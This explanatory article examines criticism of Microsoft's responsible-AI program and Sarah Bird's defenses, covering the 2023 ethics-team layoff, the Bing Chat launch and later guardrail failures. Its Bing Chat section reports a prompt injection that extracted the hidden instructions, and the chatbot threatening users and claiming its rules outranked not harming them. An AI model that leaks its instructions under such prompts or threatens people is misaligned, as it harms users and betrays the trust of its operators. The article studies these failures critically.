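# Criticism of Microsoft's Responsible-AI Program and Sarah Bird's Responses

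## Sarah Bird's job and how Microsoft organizes responsible AI

Sarah Bird, a computer scientist, is Microsoft's Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI and leads the engineering side of that work. "Responsible AI" is Microsoft's term for the steps it takes to keep its AI systems in line with six principles it adopted in 2018. Bird's team does much of the practical work of finding ways a system can go wrong, building tests for those failures, and building controls that make them less likely.

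The program drew heavy criticism in early 2023, when Microsoft was putting technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, into its search engine and other products. Critics have made three main charges:

- Microsoft weakened the link between its principles and its products when it eliminated its Ethics and Society team in March 2023.
- Microsoft put speed before caution in releasing OpenAI's technology.
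- Microsoft relies on product-centered safety, and that approach is too narrow.

Product-centered safety means managing AI risk through tests and guardrails in each product. The people who build the product do most of this work. A guardrail is a control around an AI model, such as a filter on what users type or what the model returns.

Bird has answered some of these criticisms herself. Other executives and company spokespeople have answered the rest, and their statements are not evidence of what Bird thinks.

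### Bird's career

Bird studied computer engineering at the University of Texas. *Meet the Woman in Charge of Responsible AI at Microsoft* (Kertscher, 2024), a profile in the university's alumni magazine, reports that she worked at IBM as a student and at 19 was helping to design the Xbox 360's processor. She then earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, where her advisers included Dave Patterson, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. She first came to Microsoft in 2013, while still a doctoral student, according to *Bird's eye view*, an August 2023 interview in CTech.

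At Microsoft she helped found FATE, a research group that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. CTech dates the group to 2016. Kertscher gives 2017 and credits Bird with starting it, as does Mukherjee (2026) in *‘Evaluation is one of the most important tools’*. Microsoft's official biography, *Sarah Bird*, lists her as one of several founding researchers, which is the safer description. 2016 also fits better with her later career, since CTech places her at Facebook for a year and a half between 2017 and 2019. There she was a founding member of the company's AI ethics group.

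Back at Microsoft, she led the responsible-AI work on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code. She also led the cross-company team charged with developing the new Bing responsibly, according to TWIML's *Sarah Bird*, a speaker biography. Microsoft relaunched the search engine in February 2023 with Bing Chat, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Bird therefore worked directly on the product at the center of the criticism about speed.

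CTech reported in August 2023 that 85 people worked under Bird. It described a single responsible-AI department headed by Natasha Crampton, with Bird in charge of the engineering arm. Microsoft's documents describe a looser structure, in which Crampton's office coordinates research, policy and engineering teams across the company. They do not make clear whether Bird reported to Crampton.

Bird still held the job in late 2026. The AI Accelerator Institute listed her as a speaker for October 29, 2026, and described the same duties as her Microsoft biography: finding new risks, creating ways to test for them, and building controls, both for Microsoft and for customers who build on its systems. Her recent work concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Her team released ASSERT, an open-source tool that automates safety tests, and the Agent Control Specification,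 an open standard for limiting what an agent may do. She also heads Microsoft's engineering and research site in New York.

### Who did what in early 2023

Several groups at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, and their names are easy to confuse.

The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, wrote the company-wide rules. In 2023 Crampton led the office and reported to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. According to an undated Microsoft training page, the office also helps staff and customers adopt responsible-AI practices, reviews sensitive uses of AI, and helps shape new laws and standards.

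Researchers had an advisory role. Some worked in FATE, and some sat on the Aether Committee, a company-wide body of specialists in technology, ethics, law and policy. Smith and the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz founded the committee in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. It makes recommendations to senior leaders and to the Office. Bird was a member of the committee.

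Bird's engineering group built tests and tools, including safety tools that Microsoft sells to its cloud customers. She gave CTech the example of hate speech, which expert linguists categorized using a 20-page Microsoft guideline. Her team turned the guideline into instructions for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which could then score conversations automatically at close to human quality, making testing much faster.

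The Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the principles to their products. A former member told the technology newsletter Platformer that people would read the principles and respond, "I don't know how this applies." In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, employees say the group of engineers, designers and philosophers created rules where none existed. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

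Product teams built and shipped the products. Some of their members served as "Responsible AI Champions" alongside their ordinary jobs, advising colleagues and passing concerns upward. Microsoft's training page says champions focus on informing decision-makers "instead of policing".

The Responsible AI Council sat above all these groups, and Smith chaired it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. A committee of Microsoft's board oversaw the whole program. In a May 2023 Microsoft blog post, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job.

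### The six principles and the Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Few people would object to any of them, but they are too general to guide an engineer's daily work. The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook, is meant to provide that guidance.

Microsoft released the first version internally in the fall of 2019. Bird told CTech that it was "not very actionable" because it called for fair systems but gave teams little guidance on how to make them fair, and teams struggled. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second version, which Microsoft made public in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). This version was in force during the events of early 2023.

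The Standard breaks each principle into goals, and each goal into requirements that a team must meet. Accountability, for instance, includes the goal that teams assess the impact of every AI system. The requirements under that goal specify when to write the assessment, who must review it, and how often to update it. The Standard also points to any Microsoft tools or recommended practices that help with a requirement.

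Bird divides fairness into three problems that need different tests. The first is quality of service, meaning whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers, and Microsoft concluded that its own testing before release had not covered enough kinds of speech. The second problem is allocation. For example, a model that helps decide who gets credit may predict accurately from past data and still reinforce old imbalances. The third is representation, which matters most for chatbots because it concerns whether the text they produce stereotypes or demeans people.

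### An imagined feature, from idea to launch

The feature in the following example is invented, but the steps come from the 2022 Standard and Microsoft's descriptions of its process.

Suppose a Microsoft product team in January 2023 wants to build a feature that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The team begins with an Impact Assessment, a document that sets out what the feature is for, whom it affects and what harm it could do. The people affected include both the applicants and the recruiters who buy the product. The Standard, which Microsoft (2022) published in full, requires the team to secure "all required approvals" from its designated reviewers before development starts. A reviewer could delay the project at this stage by withholding approval.

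Ranking applicants also triggers a second check. Teams must report a project to the Office of Responsible AI as a "Sensitive Use" if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities
- risk significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict a person's human rights

Getting a job is a life opportunity, so the Office would question the team, consult specialists, and set extra conditions the project had to meet to go ahead. For an especially novel or high-impact case, it could also seek advice from a panel of experts from across the company.

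A Sensitive Uses review could end in a refusal. *Governing AI*, a Microsoft policy paper from May 2023, describes a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. After a review, Microsoft judged the use premature and turned down the deal. The Office had handled more than 600 reviews since July 2019, but the paper does not say how many ended in a refusal.

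Meanwhile the designers might ask the Ethics and Society team for help. A session of Judgment Call could reveal a problem that the assessment had missed. For example, the feature might rank an applicant low because of a gap in employment, and the applicant would never learn why. The team could press the designers to change the feature, but by then it had only about seven members, and many product groups may never have worked with it.

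Once a working version existed, Bird's engineers could help test it. Testing might include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. It would also include measuring at scale, for example, whether the system ranked equally qualified men and women differently. If the tests revealed a problem, engineers could add a guardrail or change the system and then measure again.

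If a feature still falls short of its targets just before launch, the team must, for several of the Standard's goals, consult its reviewers and write a plan for how "the gap will be managed until it can be closed". For a Sensitive Use, the Office must also take part. Under these provisions, missing a target leads to a negotiation and does not automatically block a release. The outcome depends a good deal on how firm the reviewers are and how soon the product is due.

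Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team made the final decision on the "most sensitive, novel, and significant" matters, according to the company's training page. So the reviewers, the Office and the top executives each had some formal way to stop the imagined feature. The Ethics and Society team, the champions and Bird's group could raise a concern, test for it and argue about it, but the company's published descriptions do not mention a veto for any of them. Microsoft's descriptions of its own rules are also weak evidence of how people behaved under a deadline.

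Microsoft rewrote the Standard during the year to mid-2026, with separate requirements for AI models, the platforms that run them and finished applications. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, which still lists Crampton as Chief Responsible AI Officer, counts more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. The figure for July 2022 to May 2023 was almost 150. In the more recent period, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

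### Why Microsoft puts safety work inside products

Bird and Crampton have both defended product-centered safety, on somewhat different grounds. In Microsoft's *FYAI* (2025), a question-and-answer piece, Bird made an engineering argument that responsible AI has to be part of development from the start, "not just bolted on at the end". She treats a safety problem as a sign of poor quality, as another engineer might treat a crash or a slow response. On this view, the people building the system are best placed to fix the problem, and a specialist group like hers should give them reusable methods.

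In her May 2023 post, Crampton wrote that a single team or discipline in charge of ethical AI "was not going to meet our objectives". Microsoft had instead copied the way it handled privacy, security and accessibility, with people responsible for the work in every part of the business and a central office to coordinate them.

Neither argument shows that a company can do without a specialist team that works alongside designers. Product teams can be responsible for risks and still need someone to point out what they have overlooked. Former members of the Ethics and Society team saw that as their job.

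Bird did not run that team. Platformer reported that John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team about the cuts. Its account does not mention Bird, and no source found so far shows her taking part in the decision.

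## The March 2023 layoff of the Ethics and Society team

Microsoft moved most of the Ethics and Society team to other parts of the company in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. Platformer first reported the cuts about a week after the layoff, drawing on current and former employees and a leaked recording of a meeting. Crampton later confirmed that the final cut affected seven people. The remaining disagreement is over why Microsoft dismantled the team and what the company lost.

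### The team and its tools

At its largest, in 2020, the team had roughly 30 people. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, an undated essay by the team's leader, lists psychologists and user researchers among them, alongside the designers, engineers and ethicists. The leader argued that design schools don't teach ethics and that people seldom think of it as a design problem. The team therefore created exercises that ordinary product teams could run themselves, and published them as a "responsible innovation toolkit". It launched with three:

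- **Judgment Call** is a card game. Each player writes a review of the product from the viewpoint of someone it affects. For the hiring feature imagined earlier, an engineer might have to write as a rejected applicant.
- **Harms Modeling** takes a team through four kinds of harm: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and damage to democracy and society. The team rates each possible harm on measures such as severity and likelihood. The method copies threat modeling, in which security engineers list the ways an attacker could get into a system.
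- **Community Jury** brings the people a product would affect together with the people building it. A neutral moderator runs the session, which should last at least an hour and a half.

There is little public evidence of how well these exercises worked. Microsoft's web page for the toolkit, *Responsible innovation*, presents them as an early-stage practice that the company was sharing for feedback. *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech* (Green and Lim, 2020), which draws on a World Economic Forum study of Microsoft, lists Judgment Call and Community Jury among the tools that help change how teams behave, but it does not name a product that either one changed. The Ethics and Society team is not one of the three groups the article describes at the center of Microsoft's responsible-AI structure. The team's influence probably depended on whether product groups wanted its help.

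### From 30 people to none

The October 2022 reorganization left about seven people on the team. Platformer obtained audio of a meeting that John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, held with the team afterward. Montgomery said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high". They wanted to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He said much of the team would move elsewhere in the organization because of that pressure.

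One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's effects on society and that the negative effects were significant. He declined because "the pressures remain the same". When staff asked about the team's future, he said it was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving from a central hub to the individual product teams.

Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reported that Montgomery had assured the remaining employees their jobs were safe. In the remarks Platformer published, he promised that the team would continue in some form but made no promise about anyone's job.

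The members who stayed joined daily meetings with the group building Bing Chat, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article republished by Communications Today. In December, Montgomery told them by email that their work was still vital and that more teams "will also need our help". But they told Platformer that there were now too few of them to carry out their plans.

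On March 6, 2023, members of the Ethics and Society team received an invitation to a video call at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time for a "business critical update". On the call they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The layoff was part of a wider round of 10,000 job cuts.

In her May 2023 post for Microsoft, Crampton wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder". She said Microsoft based this decision on its experience of which structures work best for spreading responsible-AI practices.

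Montgomery's explanation is more revealing because he gave it privately to the people affected. It is strong evidence that commercial pressure drove the October transfers, but weaker evidence about the March layoff, which came about five months later during company-wide cuts. The two explanations can both be true, since an executive in a hurry may sincerely believe that specialists are more useful inside product teams.

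Outside analysts had less evidence for their explanations. In TechTarget's *Reasons for and effects of Microsoft cutting AI ethics unit*, Ray Wang of Constellation Research repeated hearsay that the team was slowing down work related to OpenAI. William McKeon-White of Forrester speculated that Microsoft might be handing more of its ethics work to OpenAI.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

A 2022 memo best shows how the team worked. It concerned Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written descriptions into pictures. Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022, the same month as the reorganization.

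In testing, researchers had typed only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. They wrote that the resulting images were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". They warned that such images could damage the artist's brand, and that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand.

The team also worried about a change to OpenAI's terms that gave users full ownership of the images they made. The team thought it "ethically suspect" to tell someone they owned what was in effect a copy, and thought it likely that few artists had agreed to the use of their work as training data. The photo agency Getty Images raised the same issue in court in February 2023, when it sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million of its pictures without permission.

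The memo listed several possible remedies, two of which Platformer described. Microsoft could block users from entering the names of living artists, or it could build a marketplace that offered an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. The block was an ordinary guardrail and would have been fairly simple to build, though users could try to get around it by describing a style without naming the artist. The marketplace would have required a new business to sign up artists and handle payments, but it addressed a harm that a filter could not. The tool might take work away from artists even if it never copied anyone's style exactly.

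Employees said Microsoft adopted neither idea and launched the tool anyway. Microsoft said it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo led to more work by its responsible-AI team. These accounts don't contradict each other, since Microsoft could have rejected both proposals and made some other change. But Platformer's report doesn't describe the change, so an outsider can't tell whether it dealt with the problem of artists' styles.

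The memo partly supports the critics, because it shows that the team spotted a real problem before launch. It also shows the limits of what the team could do. The team wrote the memo before the layoff, and probably before the reorganization. If the employees are right, the team lost the argument over its two main proposals while it still had most of its members.

### The criticism and Microsoft's staffing figures

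One main criticism of the layoff was that Microsoft had kept its rules but lost the people who explained how to apply them. Cansu Canca, an AI ethicist at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that relying on the Office of Responsible AI reduced ethics to "rules and compliance", and that principles are only a starting point. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft no longer had a central team of ethicists to research potential harms and work on broad ways to reduce them. An employee told Platformer that the layoff left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products.

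The other criticism was that Microsoft had lost an independent voice. *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, making a version of this argument. On a visit some years earlier, she had seen that Microsoft had spread ethical principles across the organization, and she believed the company meant well. But she thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team.

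The Ethics and Society team was separate from the product teams it advised, but not independent of the executives who set those teams' deadlines. It belonged to Microsoft's AI organization, which was hurrying to release OpenAI's models.

Microsoft responded mainly by citing its staffing. A spokesperson told Meyer and TechTarget that the company had expanded the Office of Responsible AI and, over six years, increased the number of people in product teams "dedicated to ensuring we adhere to our AI principles". Crampton told the Times that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics. An undated Microsoft feature also refers to "hundreds of employees" and profiles three of them: one works on responsible-AI policy, one coordinates the champions program, and one oversees research.

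Crampton's May count of nearly 350 people, across policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions, included 129 full-time staff. The remaining 220 or so combined the work with other duties, so "hundreds" is accurate only if it includes them.

Microsoft still had employees working on responsible AI after the layoff. The seven people it laid off equaled only about 5 percent of its full-time staff in the field. Crampton's count may include some former members of the team who had moved to other groups.

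The claim of growth is less informative. Crampton measured it from 2017, when Microsoft's responsible-AI efforts began, so the number of people was almost certain to rise. A six-year comparison can't show whether that number fell between the reorganization and the layoff. The published figures also don't show how many people did the Ethics and Society team's job of meeting with designers to ask whom a product might hurt. If the 85 people who worked under Bird by August 2023 were all full time, engineers building tests and tools may have been a large part of that total.

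### Why headcount does not settle the question

A company can employ many people to find problems without giving any of them the power to delay a product. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. They found that these staff had far more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with anyone's work, but fixing it can take up a product team's time or require the team to drop a feature it wants to sell.

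One interviewee, an applied scientist, joined a major product launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team kept the disputed feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) likewise reports that product managers hold the authority and that ethics staff meet resistance when their advice would delay a launch.

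Neither paper is about Microsoft in particular, but they suggest better questions about its reorganization than how many people it employed: who could refuse to approve a product, whether that person's manager had a launch date to meet, and who settled disagreements.

After the layoff, Microsoft's reviewers could still withhold approval, and the Office of Responsible AI could still set conditions on sensitive projects. However, five current and former employees told the Times that the company did not consistently enforce or follow the Office's guidelines. The layoff eliminated a group that raised objections as its job and did not work for the product team in question, though the group had no known veto and so was not a formal check. Members who moved to product teams kept their expertise but probably reported to managers who needed to ship products.

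There is also a reasonable case for Microsoft's approach. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* notes that product teams often consult ethics staff late, for example after training a model. Someone inside the product team can raise a concern much earlier. Microsoft also had more than 145,000 employees when Green and Lim described it, and even 30 specialists could not have worked closely with every product group. These are good reasons to put specialists in product teams, but weaker reasons to close the center, since Microsoft could have kept a small team to support the people it had moved.

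### What Bird has said

Bird appears to have made no public comment on the layoff. Her interview with CTech five months later covers the launch of Bing Chat and its mistakes in some detail but does not mention the Ethics and Society team.

Bird called the first Responsible AI Standard "not very actionable", which is much the same problem that the former employee described when saying that people read the principles and didn't know how to apply them. Bird had some responsibility for the rules herself, since her Microsoft biography credits her with contributing to the Standard.

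The Ethics and Society team's solution was to send people to work through the problem with designers. Bird instead pointed to more detailed rules and to a foundation of tools that Microsoft had spent years building, so that "everything we worked on would be reusable". Microsoft published the second Standard, promising "specific, actionable guidance", in June 2022, four months before it broke up most of the team. Executives may have concluded that clearer rules made the team less necessary, but none of them is on record as saying so, and Bird's remark is not evidence that she supported the layoff.

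Bird's approach has a clear advantage in scale. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff reached many more product teams when they built their measurements into shared systems that engineers already used. But the approach works best for harms that someone has already defined. Bird's team could automate the scoring of hate speech because Microsoft already had a detailed guideline for categorizing it. With Bing Image Creator, someone first had to notice that a picture could be harmless to the user and still hurt an artist who had never used the product.

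## Bing Chat, OpenAI's models and the charge of speed over caution

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and began letting people on a waitlist use its chatbot the same day. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said, "A race starts today." Within ten days, Bing Chat had threatened one user and declared its love for another, and Microsoft had strictly limited the length of conversations.

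Critics say Microsoft should have found these failures before the public did, and that it was too rushed to look for them properly.

### What happened after the launch

Bing Chat combined a language model with results from Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft did not name the model at first. On March 14, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing Chat preview had run on an early version of it for five weeks, GeekWire reported.

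Microsoft steered the model partly with a "metaprompt", a set of instructions that the system reads along with the user's message. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) gives the example "communicate in the user's language of choice". Other instructions told the chatbot to call itself Bing and to keep its code name, Sydney, secret. After about a day, a user got the chatbot to reveal its instructions, including the code name, with a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model treat a user's words as new instructions.

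Marvin von Hagen repeated the trick and posted the results on Twitter. He later asked Bing Chat what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat. It also told him that its rules were "more important than not harming you".

The best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was "not happily married" (Fortune, 2023). Bing Chat could not act on its threats because it could only search and write, but Microsoft had put it in a search engine, which many people trust for facts.

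Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model and produce a tone the company had not intended. This kind of chatbot bases each answer on the conversation so far, so a strange exchange early on can make later answers stranger. CTech reported that the Sydney character emerged in conversations of 15 or more questions.

Microsoft's main fix was to limit sessions to five turns. It also made the chatbot end a conversation when someone asked about its feelings. Many users complained that the changes made the chatbot useless. Microsoft later raised the limit in stages to 30 turns, well beyond the point where Sydney used to appear, so it had presumably made other improvements by then.

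Critics told GBH that Microsoft might not have studied what happened when someone kept the chatbot talking, and that more laboratory testing could have caught the problem. The speed of the failures supports this criticism, since the limited group with access to the preview took only days to find behavior that Microsoft then had to suppress. A few testers told to argue with the chatbot for two hours might have found it too. But nobody has published how often ordinary long conversations went wrong, so it is hard to say how many such tests Microsoft would have needed.

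### The complaints Microsoft missed

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In November 2022, about eleven weeks before the launch, a user also warned Microsoft on its support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. The chatbot had told her that she was "irrelevant and doomed" and that trying to report it was useless.

Another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor. The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

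Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that lessons from the India tests had informed the new Bing.

A handful of forum posts doesn't prove that the problem was common, and Semafor conceded that executives could be forgiven for not reading them. It criticized Microsoft more harshly for not expecting trouble after its experience with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Semafor also faulted Microsoft for not disclosing the India tests at first, since transparency is one of the company's own six principles.

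Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said at the time of the launch that there would probably be some mistakes, but that the company had developed its AI principles since Tay. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built "bespoke measurement pipelines" before the release, and that some of the work was "without precedent".

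Even if Smith's account is accurate, the testing could have had a large gap, because a measurement pipeline counts only the failures people design it to count. After Tay, hate speech was an obvious failure to test for, but a chatbot turning possessive or vindictive after 20 questions was less obvious. The forum posts were valuable because they described that kind of failure while there was still time to test for it.

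### Evidence of haste inside the company

The missed complaints could have been ordinary carelessness, so the case that Microsoft knowingly chose speed over caution depends more on what people inside the company and at OpenAI were saying.

In April 2023 the New York Times reported that Microsoft employees had warned about the technology before the launch, and that the Ethics and Society team still had concerns afterward. Warnings alone are weak evidence of haste, because any company that employs ethicists should expect them to raise objections. The Times also published part of an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote that worrying at that point about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error".

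Critics of the AI industry often cite the email. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes it beside Nadella's remark about a race, as evidence that competition leads companies to release the first product they can instead of the safest. One executive's email is not company policy, and the quoted words allow for caution about problems that nobody can fix later. But the email is consistent with what John Montgomery privately told the Ethics and Society team about pressure from Nadella and Scott.

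The trouble with Schillace's rule is that someone has to decide in advance which problems can wait. Microsoft could correct Bing Chat's tone with an update, but it could do less to correct a false statement about a real person once other people had read it.

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about building its early model into Bing, because the model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. OpenAI knew the model best, and it had identified the type of failure that later made headlines. Digital Trends, which summarized the story, concluded that Microsoft seemed to have ignored the warning. That slightly overstates the case, since Microsoft may have heard the warning and decided that its guardrails were good enough.

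### The GPT-4 test in India

A more serious allegation concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed advanced models. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review. The review was supposed to happen before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through it.

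Yet Microsoft reportedly gave GPT-4 to some Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. The New York Times reported on the test in 2024, and The New Yorker covered it again in April 2026 in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, these users did not know they were trying an unreleased model.

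According to the summary, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, and OpenAI's leaders were not told at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile, though perhaps some staff knew and the leaders did not. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

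Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first told the Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker investigation, but that timing is doubtful, and Microsoft may have confirmed it as early as 2024.

The confirmation settles which model Microsoft used. The claim that nobody cleared the test still rests on the reporting, though it is detailed. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the board's review does not contradict that claim, because the review could have come between the test in India and the wider launch.

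A review before release is meant to protect people outside the company from a model whose behavior nobody has examined. Microsoft might also argue that a small trial is different from a release, but that would be a poor defense because the users in India were outside the company. It isn't known whether the forum complaints of November 2022 came from people using GPT-4 or an older model.

This episode damages Microsoft's case for its own program more than any other evidence about speed. If the reports are right, Microsoft had a check on paper that applied to this very model, and people went around the board anyway. That is more serious than missing a forum post, which is a failure of attention. Madhyamam's account does not mention Bird or identify who at Microsoft approved the test.

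### Bird's defense

Bird gave her fullest answer on Bing Chat to CTech in August 2023. She said people often asked her how Microsoft could release so many products based on GPT-4 so quickly and still be responsible. She answered that Microsoft had already spent years on reusable tools, so the safety work had taken longer than the short gap between getting a model and launching a product.

GPT-4 also made testing faster, because it could score conversations against the 20-page hate-speech guideline. Engineers could change the system, run a large batch of test conversations, and see whether hate speech went up or down. Bird said she would never have thought this possible a year earlier, but she also told CTech that "no single technology can be the solution".

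This is a good reply to the assumption that fast work must be careless, but it is less convincing as an explanation of Sydney. An automatic scorer is useful only if the test conversations resemble those people will actually have, and Microsoft did not yet have a settled standard for scoring human-like behavior. When CTech asked about Sydney six months after the launch, Bird said her team was still working with researchers and linguists on when such behavior was acceptable and "when is it crossing the line".

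Bird's other defense was that her team fixed problems quickly. "We worked for a long time to get the technology ready," she said, "but it was not fully tested until it reached the users." Her team had expected this and designed the system to change quickly. Every day, engineers looked for patterns in examples that users had shared and adjusted the system, for instance by rewriting the instructions in its prompt. Bird described a time of "very rapid problem solving" and said the team was very happy with the outcome.

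Events largely support what Bird said about speed. Microsoft had opened the preview to only some people at first, and it limited conversations within ten days of the launch. Laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that thousands of users will try, so a company that plans for surprises is in a better position than one that assumes its tests have caught everything.

But Bird's statement also supports much of the critics' case. If users completed the testing, they were the first to encounter the failures. People who joined a preview waitlist had at least agreed to try something unfinished, but the users in India had not knowingly agreed to try GPT-4.

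Some of the people affected were not users and had not chosen to test anything. In April 2023, ChatGPT generated a false story that Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had sexually harassed a student on a trip to Alaska. Turley wrote a newspaper column denying it. When the Washington Post asked Bing about it, Bing repeated the accusation and cited his column as one of its sources. CTech reported that Turley had nobody to ask for a correction. Bird responded that Bing still made mistakes and that Microsoft had "an active research effort" to reduce them.

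Rapid repair also depends on complaints reaching someone who can act on them. After February 2023 they did, helped by front-page coverage in the New York Times. A user in India had reported a similar failure on a Microsoft forum, but the representative there did not recognize the product. Bird's published interview does not cover the complaints from India or explain why the system she described did not pick them up.

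The repairs did not always last. In February 2024, a year after the launch, users again got the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten them and encourage suicide. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that people using the service as intended would not see such answers.

Bird later discussed Tay and Bing Chat on a Microsoft-sponsored podcast, TWIML's *How Microsoft Scales Testing and Safety for Generative AI with Sarah Bird*. She described layered defenses, in which several controls back one another up, and fast responses to unforeseen behavior, and she argued for combining automated tests with human judgment. This is recognizably the approach she had described to CTech, with more emphasis on keeping a single missed failure from reaching the user.

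### Later launches: DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

Two decisions in 2025 are some evidence of whether poor test results can delay a launch at Microsoft. Both concern other companies' models, which Microsoft offers through Azure, its cloud service.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American systems at a much lower price, on January 20, 2025. Microsoft added it to Azure nine days later and said it had red-teamed the model first. Nine days is a short time to examine a new model from an outside developer, but it is consistent with Bird's argument about reusable tools, because a company with automated tests can run them on a new model almost at once. The timing alone doesn't show whether the testing was efficient or inadequate.

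Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, just after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. Microsoft's red-team tests reportedly went badly, and Microsoft at first offered the model only to selected customers in a preview. It made Grok 4 more widely available in September.

The bad result delayed wider access to the model by weeks but did not keep it off Azure. Similarly, the Responsible AI Standard allows a product team that misses a target to negotiate a plan.

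The comparison with Bing Chat has limits. Grok's failures were already notorious, so caution was easy to justify inside the company. In Semafor's summary of his argument, AI ethics consultant Reid Blackman thought it "a hopeless strategy" to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law does not require. Holding back Grok 4 required no such sacrifice because it was one of many models Azure customers could choose from, whereas delaying Bing Chat in February 2023 would have meant giving up a lead over Google.

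## Doubts about safety built as product features

With a slower launch, Microsoft might have caught Bing Chat's strange behavior before the public did, but more time would not resolve other doubts about its method. Critics say that Microsoft often improves its guardrails only after someone has been hurt, that its tools treat the symptoms of unreliable models, and that a product can pass every safety test and still serve a harmful purpose.

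### Guardrails repaired after harm

In January 2024, fake nude images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across Twitter. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were making sexual images of celebrities with Designer, a Microsoft tool that generates images from text.

A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was investigating and had "large teams" working on guardrails. The spokesperson added that Microsoft's rules banned such images and that people who kept trying to make them could lose access. Microsoft then added protections to Designer.

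The statement neither confirmed nor denied that the images came from Designer. If they did, a written rule and existing filters had both failed, and the fix could protect only future targets. Like the artists in the 2022 Bing Image Creator memo, Swift did not have to use the product to be harmed by it.

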